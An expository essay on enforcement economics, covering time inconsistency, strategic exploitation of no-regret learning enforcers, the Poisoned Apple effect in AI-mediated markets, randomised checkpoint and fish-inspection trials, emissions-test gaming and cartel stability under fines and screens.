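The freedom to revise a rule can weaken it even if the enforcer learns nothing new about the agents. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a plan can be best when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, which they called time inconsistency. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them may be worth the cost, so people who foresee this build houses there.

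The same thing can happen with a deadline. Suppose five waste sites must each install a filter by the end of the year or close. A filter costs 20, closing would cost an operator 50, and a site without a filter causes 12 in harm over the next year. The law requires the town to treat all late sites alike.

If one site is late, the town loses only 10 by closing it because the other sites can take its waste. That is less than the harm of letting it continue, so the town closes it. If all five are late, the town would lose 100 by closing them because nobody would be left to take the waste. The harm from an extension is only 60, so the town grants one.

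No site would miss the deadline alone, since it would save 20 and lose 50. But if all five expect an extension, they can all ignore the deadline and save 20 each. A site that installed a filter while the others waited would pay 20 for nothing, unless its compliance changed the town's decision. The town's freedom to decide what is best once the deadline arrives therefore makes collusion stable. If the town couldn't grant extensions, every site would install a filter, and the town would never have to close one.

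The inspection game without commitment has the same problem, because the inspector would rather not inspect once everyone obeys. More data about the agents wouldn't solve this, since the enforcer already knows what they will do.

### Enforcers that learn from experience

An enforcer can adjust its monitoring based on what has worked instead of planning it. But the enforcer is then learning too, and a patient agent can exploit how it learns.

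Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a player can earn in a repeated game against a no-regret learner. They compare this with the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the other side plays a best response. Under mild assumptions, the player can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner without announcing a strategy, because the learner eventually responds to steady behaviour.

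This hurts the town in the inspection game. Suppose the site violates at random on 19% of days. The town loses 2.85 a day on average if it stays away and 2.95 if it inspects, so a no-regret town learns to stay away. The site then earns 1.9 a day, and it has become the leader because the town learns from experience. If the town committed instead, it would lose only about 0.5 a day and the site would obey.

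The site can also obey for a long time and then violate. Suppose it obeys for 800 days. Staying away would have saved the town 2 a day in inspection costs, so staying away is now 1,600 ahead of inspecting. The site then violates every day. Each violation reduces the lead by 8, so a town that always follows whichever option has the better overall record stays away for another 200 days. Over the 1,000 days, the site earns 2,000, or 2 a day, and the town has no regret because inspecting every day would have cost it just as much.

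Deng and colleagues call learners of this type mean-based. Such a learner rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another's. Several popular no-regret methods work this way, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with higher total payoffs.

#### Earning more than a committed player

Because the town has only two actions, inspecting and staying away, it can't lose more than this in the long run. Deng and colleagues prove that against a no-regret learner with two actions, the opponent's average payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value, which for the site is 2. The same limit applies in games where the two players' payoffs always have the same sum.

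With three actions, a mean-based learner can do worse. Deng and colleagues prove this with an artificial game, shown here with the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent plays Top | 0, slightly above 0 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An opponent that commits to a strategy can't earn more than 0. It gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its losses from playing Top at least cancel any gains it makes when the learner plays Right.

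But the opponent can play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, and Middle's total falls to -500. In the second half, Left soon falls behind. Middle earns 1 a round but needs the whole half to make up its earlier losses, so the learner plays Right, whose total is 0. The opponent earns close to 1,000 in total, an average of about 1 a round.

The learner earns about 0 over the 1,000 rounds. No single action played throughout would have earned it noticeably more, so it has almost no regret by the ordinary measure. But it would have earned almost 500 more if it had played Middle every time it played Right. This shortfall is its swap regret, the most it could have gained by replacing each action with another every time it was played, where each action can have a different replacement. A learner has no swap regret if this shortfall, averaged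 over all rounds, approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that, conversely, for any learner that doesn't keep its swap regret low, there is some game in which an opponent can earn significantly more than that value, although the game built for the proof may give the opponent many actions.

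An enforcer that learns by algorithm should therefore check for swap regret. Software can do this by taking the occasions when the enforcer used a given monitoring method and comparing the results with what each alternative would have achieved on those occasions, instead of only comparing overall records. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that the opponent's advantage can disappear very slowly, and that games with private information or sequential moves need stronger conditions. Both are common in enforcement. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) finds that requiring no swap regret can lower a learner's rewards, because its choices also affect how the other side learns.

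Removing swap regret doesn't restore the town's leadership either. The inspection game has only two actions, so a town with no regret also has no swap regret, and the site still earns almost 2 a day. The town would do better to announce an inspection probability of 0.26 and stop learning.

Learning has one advantage for an enforcer that can't commit. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) finds that the need to gather data keeps an enforcer vigilant and lowers the equilibrium rate of infractions. The town's game shows why this could happen. The site can violate on 20% of days in equilibrium because a visit costs the town 2. If each visit also produced information worth 1 to the town, the net cost would be 1, and the site could violate on only 10% of days before the town preferred to inspect.

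### The Poisoned Apple effect

Agents can also influence how rules are revised by changing what the enforcer expects them to do. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose an AI model to bargain, negotiate or persuade on their behalf. A regulator chooses the market rules, such as whether the models may exchange free-form messages and how many rounds they have. When a new model appears, the regulator again works out how the parties would behave under each available set of rules and picks the best set.

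In the paper's main example, the regulator wants a fair division. Under the original rules, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50, and the fairness score is a perfect 1.00. Alice then releases a new model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to another set of rules, under which fairness is 0.990 and neither party uses the new model. But Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Releasing the model changed the rules in her favour even though she never used it, which Shapira and colleagues call the Poisoned Apple effect.

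A waste site could do something similar by buying a lorry that can dump quietly at night. The town might respond by moving its only inspector from days to nights. The site could then leave the lorry in the garage and dump its waste in daylight.

To measure how often the effect arises, Shapira and colleagues used records of 80,100 simulated games between 13 language models, collected by another project for a different purpose. They estimated the payoffs for each pair of models under each set of rules, then calculated what would happen if each possible group of models gained one more. This gave 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each regulatory goal. Adding a model often helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, neither party used the new model after the regulator changed the rules.

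Letting the regulator ban models made the problem worse at first. When the regulator could ban one model, the share of opposing payoff changes that came from a Poisoned Apple rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games with a fairness goal, and from 12.8% to 23.3% in negotiation games with the same goal. The power to ban gives the regulator more combinations of rules and bans to choose from, and a new model can change which combination looks best. The best response may even be to ban a different model. With the power to ban many models, the regulator can remove most of the threats, so the share eventually falls.

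These figures are calculated, and Shapira and colleagues say they haven't observed the effect in a real market. The calculation also leaves out the decision to release a model, so the rates measure how often a release would have this effect, not how often anyone would make one for that purpose. The AI models are fairly old and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The regulator in the calculation is unusually responsive because it knows every payoff and always chooses the best rules for the new situation.

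Under the old rules, fairness would have been 0.976 instead of 0.990, so the example does not show that the regulator should have kept them either. After 43% to 53% of releases, the original rules were no longer the best available. A commitment to keep them would help only if it discouraged the release, and that depends on what Alice could earn by using her model under those rules.

### Committing to how the rule will change

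An enforcer can keep much of the benefit of learning if it decides in advance how it will revise the rule. In the ratchet effect example, the town could promise to lower next year's limit by one third of the plant's cut this year. The plant cuts its discharge by 6 units in the first year, and the limit falls from 10 to 8. In the second year it again discharges 4 units and collects the bonus on 4 units, down from 6 the year before. It earns 8 over the two years, compared with 6 if it hides its ability.

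| Policy for the second year | Total discharge | Plant's profit | Bonuses the town pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the limit at 10 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Decide after seeing the first year | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Lower the limit by a third of the cut | 8 | 8 | 20 |

If the plant doesn't discount the future, any promised reduction of less than half the cut would work. The town gets the same discharge as with a permanent limit and pays 4 less in bonuses. But the town must keep its promise after the first year, when setting the limit at 4 would be cheaper.

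Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules difficult and slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by making new policy rules take effect only after two years. A delay would reduce the temptation to grant last-minute extensions to the five sites without filters. But it would also give a firm two years to exploit each new method, which would work badly in the redesign example. The town could meet both needs by fixing the deadlines and sanctions while letting the inspector update his list of known methods every day.

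*Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) gives a more exact example of a revision rule. A principal pays two agents according to their output, and the rate of pay falls as their combined output rises. The agents can therefore earn more by agreeing to work less. Suppose an agent who produces *x* while the other produces *y* is paid *x*(12 - *x* - *y*) and bears an effort cost of *x*²/2. Ignoring random variation in output, each produces 3 and nets 13.5 if they compete, but each nets 14 if they agree to produce 2.

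The principal can't observe effort, so after every *n* tasks it compares each agent's average output with what a competing agent would produce. If both averages are too far from that benchmark, it switches the agents to a less favorable payment formula for the rest of the relationship. Collusion can be profitable if they interact only a finite number of times, but the principal can make it unprofitable over an infinite horizon.

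The principal has to choose how much deviation to allow. Suppose random variation can move each result by up to 1 in either direction, and the principal tolerates a deviation of 0.5 in the average of 50 tasks. By Aguiar and colleagues' bound, the chance of wrongly flagging a given honest agent is then at most about 0.4%. But two agents who know the tolerance can agree to produce 2.6 each. They earn 14.3, more than they would by producing 2, and their averages will usually pass. Cartels can adapt in the same way to the statistical screens that authorities use. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 leaves less to gain from collusion, but the principal then needs about 25 times as many observations to keep the same bound on false alarms. The principal must also know how productive each agent is to use the test.

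How easily changing rules can be gamed also depends on what triggers a revision. If a regulator changes the rules only after somebody uses a new technology, a party can't trigger a revision just by making the technology available, but some harm occurs between the first use and the revision. Revisions triggered by measured harm are also harder to manipulate than those triggered by an agent's apparent ability, as long as the agents can't tamper with the measurement.

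A commitment to a revision procedure is itself a fixed rule about how other rules change. The limit, the list of known methods or the rate of pay may change, but agents can learn the procedure that changes it. So, like any other fixed rule, the procedure must leave agents no profitable plan for exploiting it. In the redesign example, a town with a recognition probability of 0.08 keeps updating its list of violations, but the site still profits because the updates are predictably slow.

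## How quickly people learn an enforcement rule: field experiments

The bandit bound leaves open whether people learn a fixed rule in weeks or in decades. Researchers compared predictable with unpredictable enforcement as people adapted to it in two randomised trials, one with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan and one with fisheries inspectors in Chile.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

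*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Rajasthan in which some police stations began holding alcohol checkpoints between seven and ten in the evening. Police there had hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol before 2010. Checkpoints remained rare at the control stations during the trial, where surveyors saw only seven in 925 night visits.

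Each police chief ranked the three best places in the area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then picked 75 stations at random to hold checkpoints at the top-ranked place every time and 72 to rotate among all three on random days. Another 76 stations had no campaign. The researchers also randomly varied the number of checkpoints a week (one to three) and the length of the campaign (one to three months). The police impounded the vehicles of drunk drivers they caught, and the usual fine was about $50.

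The table shows how accidents and deaths at night changed relative to the control stations, during the campaign and the 90 days after it.

| Checkpoints | Night accidents | Night deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds together | -17% | -25% |
| Rotating | -35% | -36% |
| Fixed | -8% (not significant) | -22% (not significant) |

The tables in the paper's 2024 version show that the falls of 17% and 25% are averages over rotating and fixed checkpoints. The abstracts of that version and an earlier one, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), attribute them to rotation alone. The separate figures for rotating and fixed checkpoints cover stations that used their own officers. At the other stations, teams from a reserve force ran the checkpoints, and including those stations brings the fall in accidents under rotation to about 30%. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary of an older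 draft, gives 29%.

If rotating and fixed checkpoints worked equally well, a gap in accidents as large as this would appear by chance in about one in 77 trials. Deaths are rarer, and a gap in deaths as large as the one observed would appear by chance in about half of trials, so the evidence that rotation saves more lives is weak. Fixed checkpoints may also reduce accidents, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from a 31% fall to a 15% rise.

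Some drivers may have kept the same habits but moved them to the daytime. Daytime accidents rose in areas with rotating checkpoints, and the best estimate of the rise is nearly half the size of the fall at night, though the rise could easily be due to chance. If a checkpoint only ever operates from seven to ten, drivers can predict when it will be there, even if they can't guess its location.

The researchers publicly registered the trial almost six years after the campaign ended (Banerjee 2017), so the registration can't show which results they had planned to emphasise. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, an entry in an index of policing studies, rates the trial as very rigorous and its findings as mixed.

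The number of drunk drivers caught at each checkpoint gives more direct evidence of learning. The average was about 1.3. At fixed sites the number fell by about 0.1 with each week of checking, while at rotating sites it hardly changed. Holding three checkpoints a week instead of one also lowered the catch at fixed sites by about 1 per checkpoint, but had no such effect at rotating sites. Accidents didn't fall significantly around the fixed sites, which suggests that many drivers had switched to other roads rather than stopped driving drunk.

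### What drivers learned from a checkpoint

Banerjee and colleagues treat each driver as facing a bandit problem with four options: staying at home, or driving drunk on one of three roads. Staying at home yields 0. Driving drunk on road *r* yields on average

*d* - *π* × *λ* × *c*,

where *d* is the appeal of that road, *π* is the probability the driver gives to a crackdown being under way, *λ* is the probability of meeting a checkpoint on that road on a given night of a crackdown, and *c* is the cost of meeting one. At first *π* is zero, because nobody expects a crackdown. Drivers learn only by driving, and they look ahead, so one might try a road partly to find out whether the police use it.

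The model represents a driver's belief as a count of nights with and without a checkpoint. A driver whose belief rests on eight nights, one of them with a checkpoint, puts the risk at 1/8, and at 2/9 after meeting a checkpoint on a ninth night. Fitting the model to accidents and arrests gives drivers' initial beliefs and the number of nights of experience those beliefs were equivalent to. The last column follows from the updating rule.

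| Probability | Initial belief | Nights of experience behind it | Belief after one checkpoint on that road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint on road 1 | 14.5% | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| Checkpoint on road 2 | 11.9% | 8.3 | 21% |
| Checkpoint on road 3 | 6.2% | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| Crackdown ends on a given night | 20.7% | 1,919 | 20.7% |

So seeing a single checkpoint on road 1 or 3 almost convinced a driver that a crackdown was under way, and one later trip without a checkpoint cut that belief to one half. The precision of these two estimates is hard to judge because they lie at the edge of the possible range. Drivers' beliefs about how long a crackdown would last hardly changed. They thought it had an even chance of ending within three nights, which makes sense because earlier traffic campaigns had consisted of one or two checkpoints.

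The fitted model also helps explain why the effect outlasted the campaign. Suppose a driver meets a checkpoint on road 1 and considers using road 2 instead. The next night, the driver thinks there is a 79% chance that the crackdown is still on, and this falls by about a fifth with every further night at home. But the estimated disutility of meeting a checkpoint is 72,130, on a scale where ordinary variation in a driver's inclination is about 1. With an 11.9% risk of a checkpoint during a crackdown, the expected disutility doesn't fall to 1 until the driver puts the chance of a crackdown at about 1 in 8,600, which takes 39 nights. The estimate is very imprecise (standard error 63,014), but halving it would shorten the wait by only three nights.

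The researchers could compare this with a final round of checks, which all stations were supposed to hold on road 2. Stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked there, yet they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than the control stations, though this average difference could be due to chance. The estimated effect of fixed checkpoints also disappeared 39 days after the last regular checkpoint. The exact match is luck, but a delay of several weeks is plausible. Stations that rotated their checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers on road 2 than the control stations. J-PAL estimates that the whole effect took about 91 days to wear off.

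Most drivers seem to have learned from their own encounters with checkpoints. If news had spread quickly by word of mouth, accidents should have dropped within a day or two of each checkpoint, but the data show no drop over the next three nights. Drivers who shared sightings by phone might learn much faster, as the three waste sites do.

#### The best campaign for drivers who know the rule

Banerjee and colleagues also used the fitted model to look for the best way to spend 20 checkpoints over 120 days.

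| Drivers' beliefs at the start | Police announce the campaign | Length | Share of checkpoints on road 1 | Fall in drunk driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As estimated | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct on average | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct on average | Yes | Over 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

Given drivers' actual beliefs, the police need a long campaign on all three roads, because drivers expect it to end quickly and underestimate the risk of being caught on the quieter roads. Once drivers know how the police operate, a short burst on the main road is enough, because they know that enforcement will probably last for weeks and that they could be caught on the other roads too. In the simulation, learning the rule makes drivers obey more, as the theory of random inspection predicts when the expected sanction is high enough.

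Nobody has tried these campaigns, and the last two rows assume drivers who behave as if they had a million nights of experience. Police also skipped some checkpoints, and surveyors who visited the scheduled sites found one only 63% of the time. The appendix adjusts the simulations for this, but it reports a fall of 25% for the first campaign in its text and 60% in its table.

### Selling banned fish in Chile

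Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial during the 2015 ban, when the national fisheries agency sent inspectors to street markets. Fish vendors there travel in groups called circuits, which set up in different markets on different days of the week. The trial assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and owed a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

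Inspectors kept to a regular timetable in 39 circuits, and the researchers drew the day of each visit at random in 44 others. Separately, they assigned 49 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to two. They sent 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties who looked like typical customers, to find out what vendors did when no inspector was around. The shoppers made about 900 visits and asked for hake even if none was on display.

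The table gives the change in the share of stalls selling hake in any form, relative to markets without the intervention, and what the agency spent per fish saved.

| Intervention | Change in percentage points | Total cost | Cost per hake saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable inspections | -19.2 | $69,190 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | -6.0 | $62,900 | $13.11 |
| One inspection a week | -16.2 | $53,476 | $4.13 |
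| Two inspections a week | -7.0 | $99,614 | $17.79 |
| Information campaign | -13 | $16,214 | $4.98 |

If predictable and unpredictable inspections were equally effective, a gap this large would arise by chance in about 4% of such trials. The predictable inspections had no significant effect, probably because vendors moved their sales. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This comparison isn't randomised, since the agency chose which market in each circuit to visit, but it fits the main result.

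The researchers varied the days of the unpredictable inspections but kept the number of visits a week constant, so a vendor who knew the quota could have sold safely after that week's visits were over, as in the four-day example. Deciding independently each day whether to inspect might have worked even better, although one month may have been too short for vendors to notice the quota.

#### Why more inspections can do worse

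An inspection gives a vendor reason to think inspections are common, which discourages selling. But the vendor also learns where inspectors look and which excuses they accept, which makes it easier to avoid a fine next time.

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a vendor chooses each day whether to sell openly, sell with precautions or not sell. Selling openly yields *v* - *Ωp*, where *v* is the profit, *Ω* is the fine and *p* is the perceived chance of an inspection. Precautions cost *c* and let the vendor escape the fine with probability *g*, so selling with them yields *v* - *c* - *Ωp*(1 - *g*). Vendors estimate *p* from the share of days on which they have seen an inspector. The probability *g* rises with the total number of inspections they have seen, but never reaches 1.

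Suppose a vendor works four days a week, earns 10 a day from hake and would owe a fine of 60 if caught. Precautions cost 1 a day. They prevent no fines until the vendor has seen four inspections, and 80% of them after that.

| | One inspection a week | Two inspections a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of inspection on a working day | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Daily profit from selling openly | -5 | -20 |
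| Daily profit with effective precautions | 6 | 3 |
| Time until the fourth inspection | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

A vendor who knows these odds obeys at first under either policy. With two inspections a week, the vendor starts selling again halfway through the month, but with one a week, the vendor doesn't start again until the ban is almost over. The extra inspections make selling less profitable, but they also let the vendor learn sooner.

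Fewer inspections are not always better. If inspectors came every working day, even an experienced vendor would lose 3 a day by selling. In one of the paper's simulations, the higher frequency works better until about the 12th period, worse until about the 24th, and better again after that. So the best frequency depends on how long the ban lasts and how good the precautions can become.

The mystery shoppers saw vendors taking such precautions. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, because inspectors rarely fined vendors for frozen fish. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell hake as frozen, and many vendors assured the shoppers that the fish was really fresh.

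Few vendors hid or froze hake at the start of the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold it were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth inspection almost all were. The tricks also seem to have spread. About 4% of vendors used them in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of the inspected ones, but they didn't appear in uninspected markets far away.

The evidence on frequency is weaker than the evidence on predictability. If one and two inspections a week worked equally well, a gap as large as 9.2 points would arise by chance in 28% of such trials. The researchers' original plan also didn't include the tests of the learning model. But inspecting twice a week cost nearly twice as much and brought no visible benefit, so an agency under the same conditions has good reason not to pay for the extra inspections.

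In Rajasthan, more frequent rotating checkpoints seemed to help. Night accidents fell by 30% with one checkpoint a week, 31% with two and 46% with three, although these estimates are too noisy to establish a trend. One explanation for the difference from the fish vendors is that drunk drivers learn less about avoiding punishment from a checkpoint than vendors learn from an inspection. Drivers can learn to take another road, but they can't hide the offense the way a vendor can hide fish in a cooler behind the price board.

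#### Telling customers about the ban

The information campaign tried to make selling hake less profitable, without changing monitoring. The agency posted letters to about 20,400 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. Hake sales fell by about 13 points, about as much as under inspections overall, though on this broad measure neither effect is quite significant at the usual 5% level.

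Vendors who faced only the information campaign didn't hide or freeze their fish. Hiding it from informed customers, unlike hiding it from an inspector, would have meant not selling it. Combining the campaign with inspections brought no clear additional benefit.

Unpredictable inspections cost slightly less per fish saved, but the government chose to expand the information campaign in 2016. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that the choice made sense because vendors might find more ways around inspections, and the agency would have to keep revising its inspections in response. The trial covered only one September, so it can't show whether vendors would have found them.

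### Rules that lasted for years

A few studies follow adaptation for longer. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention an Indian scheme to punish absent nurses that worked at first but was completely ineffective after 18 months. Health officials had undermined it. A more random schedule wouldn't have helped much, because the scheme needed officials willing to enforce it.

American air-quality monitoring is predictable and has lasted much longer. Many monitors measure fine particles only one day in six, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Eric Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare days with and without measurements near such monitors. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and local governments issued more air-quality warnings on those days. People do exploit the calendar, but the effect is small for a public schedule.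 One likely reason is that the standards apply to whole areas, so a single factory gains little by timing its emissions.

European car makers had stronger incentives. For years, regulators measured fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions with the same published laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (2016), in *From Laboratory to Road*, found that the gap between new cars' emissions on the road and in the test grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, use Dutch drivers' fuel purchases to show that gaming also rose sharply. They find that buyers probably gained on balance, because gaming made cars cheaper to produce and car makers passed on part of the saving through lower prices.

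This is probably the best example of a fixed test losing its value over time. But the European Union adopted binding emission limits in 2009, which gave manufacturers much more to gain from a good result. The loss of value could therefore reflect slow learning, a bigger reward for gaming the test, or both.

Europe introduced a new laboratory test in 2017 and later began collecting data from fuel meters inside cars. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much as in the test, partly because owners drive on petrol more often than the test assumes, so this larger gap doesn't measure cheating by manufacturers.

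Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied a quicker response in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017). Ecuador's tax authority notified firms whose reported revenue was lower than other records suggested. Firms that amended their returns reported more revenue, but also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every additional dollar of revenue. At a tax rate of 25%, a firm that admitted another $100 of revenue would owe $1 more instead of $25. Choosing firms at random wouldn't have prevented this, because the authority could check revenue much more easily than costs.

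### A trial of permanently random inspections

Random inspections can stop agents from learning when an inspector will come, but agents can still learn how to pass the inspection. The Rajasthan campaign lasted at most three months and the Chilean one lasted one month, so neither shows whether a permanently random rule would keep working.

To find out, an agency could run a trial in markets for at least three years. Half the markets would be inspected on a regular timetable. In the other half, an independent random draw each day would determine whether inspectors visited, and inspections would be as frequent on average as in the first half. The agency would publish the odds and let vendors verify the draws. Within each half, some inspectors would use the same search methods throughout, while others would update theirs every few months as mystery shoppers discovered vendors' new tricks. From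 the start, the expected fine for open selling would have to exceed the profit from it.

The shoppers would record how many stalls broke the rule each day. On inspection days, the agency could compare the shoppers' purchases with the inspectors' findings to see what share of violators the inspectors caught. Suppose violations rose under random inspections while search methods stayed the same. If the share caught fell, vendors were probably getting better at hiding. If it didn't change, vendors might be getting warnings, which the shoppers could test for by visiting other stalls just after an inspection began. If violations stayed low for all three years, that would be good evidence that a fixed rule can hold against experienced agents.

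Such a trial would need nearly seven times as many circuits as the researchers used, including about 560 with inspections, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.2-point difference like the one in the Chilean comparison of frequencies. Repeating the trial over several seasons would reduce that number, but only to the extent that each season added information about the same vendors.

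## How fixed fines and screens affect repeated collusion

Unlike the drivers in Rajasthan, who could not punish one another for staying sober, firms in a cartel can start a price war to punish a member that undercuts the others. That threat can sustain agreements that would fail if there were only one sale, such as a bidding ring in a first-price auction. An enforcement rule makes collusion less profitable, and it can also change what happens to a firm that leaves the cartel.

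### How large the fine has to be

Suppose two firms can earn a total profit of 100 per period, split equally, by agreeing on a high price. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes nearly the whole 100 once, and after that both compete and earn nothing. With a discount factor of *δ*, keeping to the agreement is worth 50 + 50*δ* + 50*δ*² + ... = 50/(1 - *δ*) to each firm, which is at least 100 if *δ* is at least 0.5. The economist James Friedman published a general version of this argument in 1971.

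Suppose an authority detects collusion with some probability in each period, and let *f* be the expected fine per firm. A firm that undercuts still risks the fine in that period, but neither firm risks a fine after they start competing. The agreement holds if (50 - *f*)/(1 - *δ*) is at least 100 - *f*, so *δ* must be at least 50/(100 - *f*).

| Chance of detection | Expected fine, if the fine is 200 | Lowest discount factor at which collusion holds |
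| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 0.526 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.625 |
| 20% | 40 | 0.833 |
| 25% | 50 | None |

Two firms with a discount factor of 0.6 can't collude if the chance of detection is 10%. If they learn to meet in private and keep no notes, and the chance falls to 2.5%, they can collude even though the fine is the same.

The table assumes that the firms resume colluding after paying a fine. If detection ends the cartel for good, its members also lose their later profits. At a 10% chance of detection, the threshold then rises from 0.625 to 0.625/0.9, or about 0.69.

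Moderate fines do not stop patient firms from colluding. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, and bids once a month, has a monthly discount factor of about 0.991. An expected fine of 40 would take four fifths of its collusive profit, but the firm would still keep to the agreement. Undercutting becomes worthwhile only when the expected fine reaches about 49.6, or 99% of the profit.

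*Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) cites studies that put the probability of detection and conviction at around 10% to 20% a year. At those odds, a fine would have to equal five to ten years of collusive profit to cancel the gain, and some firms couldn't pay that much.

### Many outcomes under the same payoffs

The two firms don't have to split the profit equally. If one takes 70 and the other 30, the firm with 30 has more to gain by undercutting, so the agreement needs a discount factor of at least 0.7. They could also settle on a lower price or take turns. The folk theorem covers all such arrangements. Roughly, if players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it. In Friedman's version, the punishment is a return to competition, so each firm has to do better than it would under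 competition.

A fixed rule can still prevent collusion if the fines are large enough, because they are part of the firms' payoffs. With an expected fine of 20 each, a split of 70 and 30 leaves the firms with 50 and 10. They can still sustain this split, but the firm with the smaller share now needs a discount factor of at least 0.875. With an expected fine of 50 each, no split leaves both firms with a gain, however patient they are.

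The theorem implies that outcomes are hard to predict when a fine leaves some profit in collusion. Competition is still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to compete gains nothing by charging a high price. Two identical markets under the same fine could end up differently, like the five sites under the camera rule.

### A screen that strengthens the cartel

The effect of a fine also depends on who pays it when an agreement breaks down. Here is the threshold for an expected fine of 20 under different rules.

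| Who bears the expected fine | Lowest discount factor at which collusion holds |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.5 |
| Both firms, in every period of collusion | 0.625 |
| Both firms, but not one that undercuts | 0.70 |
| Only a firm that undercuts | 0.375 |

A statistical screen can accidentally lead to firms being fined for undercutting a cartel. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows how this could happen with a screen for sudden price changes. Authorities often look for these changes because they may mark the start or collapse of a cartel.

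Suppose a buyer holds an auction every period and will pay at most 100. The lowest bid wins, the two firms have no costs, and their discount factor is 0.4. Without an authority they can't collude, because sharing the work at a price of 100 is worth 50/0.6, or about 83, to each firm, while undercutting brings in almost 100.

Now an authority announces that it will examine the winning bids after the third auction. It will fine both firms 150 if it finds a break, meaning a point where every earlier winning bid differs by more than 10 from every later one. The firms agree to bid 100 in the first two auctions, 90 in the third and 0 from then on. If either firm deviates from the agreement, both bid 0 from the next auction onward.

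| Auction | Value of keeping to the agreement | Value of undercutting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 77.2 | 76 |
| Second | 68 | 40 |
| Third | 45 | -60 |

A firm that undercuts in the first auction earns almost 100. Its rival then bids 0, the winning bid drops sharply, and the authority finds a break. The firm that undercut can't prevent this, because the lowest bid sets the price. The authority fines it 150 two auctions after it undercuts. At a discount factor of 0.4, that fine is worth 24 at the time of the first auction.

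Competition follows the third auction whatever the firms do, so only the fine can stop them from undercutting each other in it. They therefore bid 90, where any cut creates a break, rather than 100, where a firm could drop to 99 without creating one.

Each firm now earns 77.2 instead of the zero it would have earned without the screen. The firms were too impatient for the threat of a price war to deter them from cheating on the cartel, but the authority's screen provides a stronger punishment. Ortner and colleagues trace the idea to earlier models by Cyrenne (1999) and Harrington (2004), in which investigating large, rapid price changes lets cartels sustain higher profits. They also cite McCutcheon (1997), who found that antitrust oversight may help a cartel by making its members less inclined to renegotiate after somebody cheats. The threat of a price war is then more believable.

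### Tests that a competitive firm can pass

Ortner and colleagues avoid this problem by using safe tests. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids is the best it could make in that auction alone, given how the others bid. A test is safe if a competitive firm passes with probability approaching one as data accumulate, in every environment the authority considers possible and even if the firm's rivals are colluding. The screen for price breaks isn't safe, because a rival can make a competitive firm fail by starting a price war.

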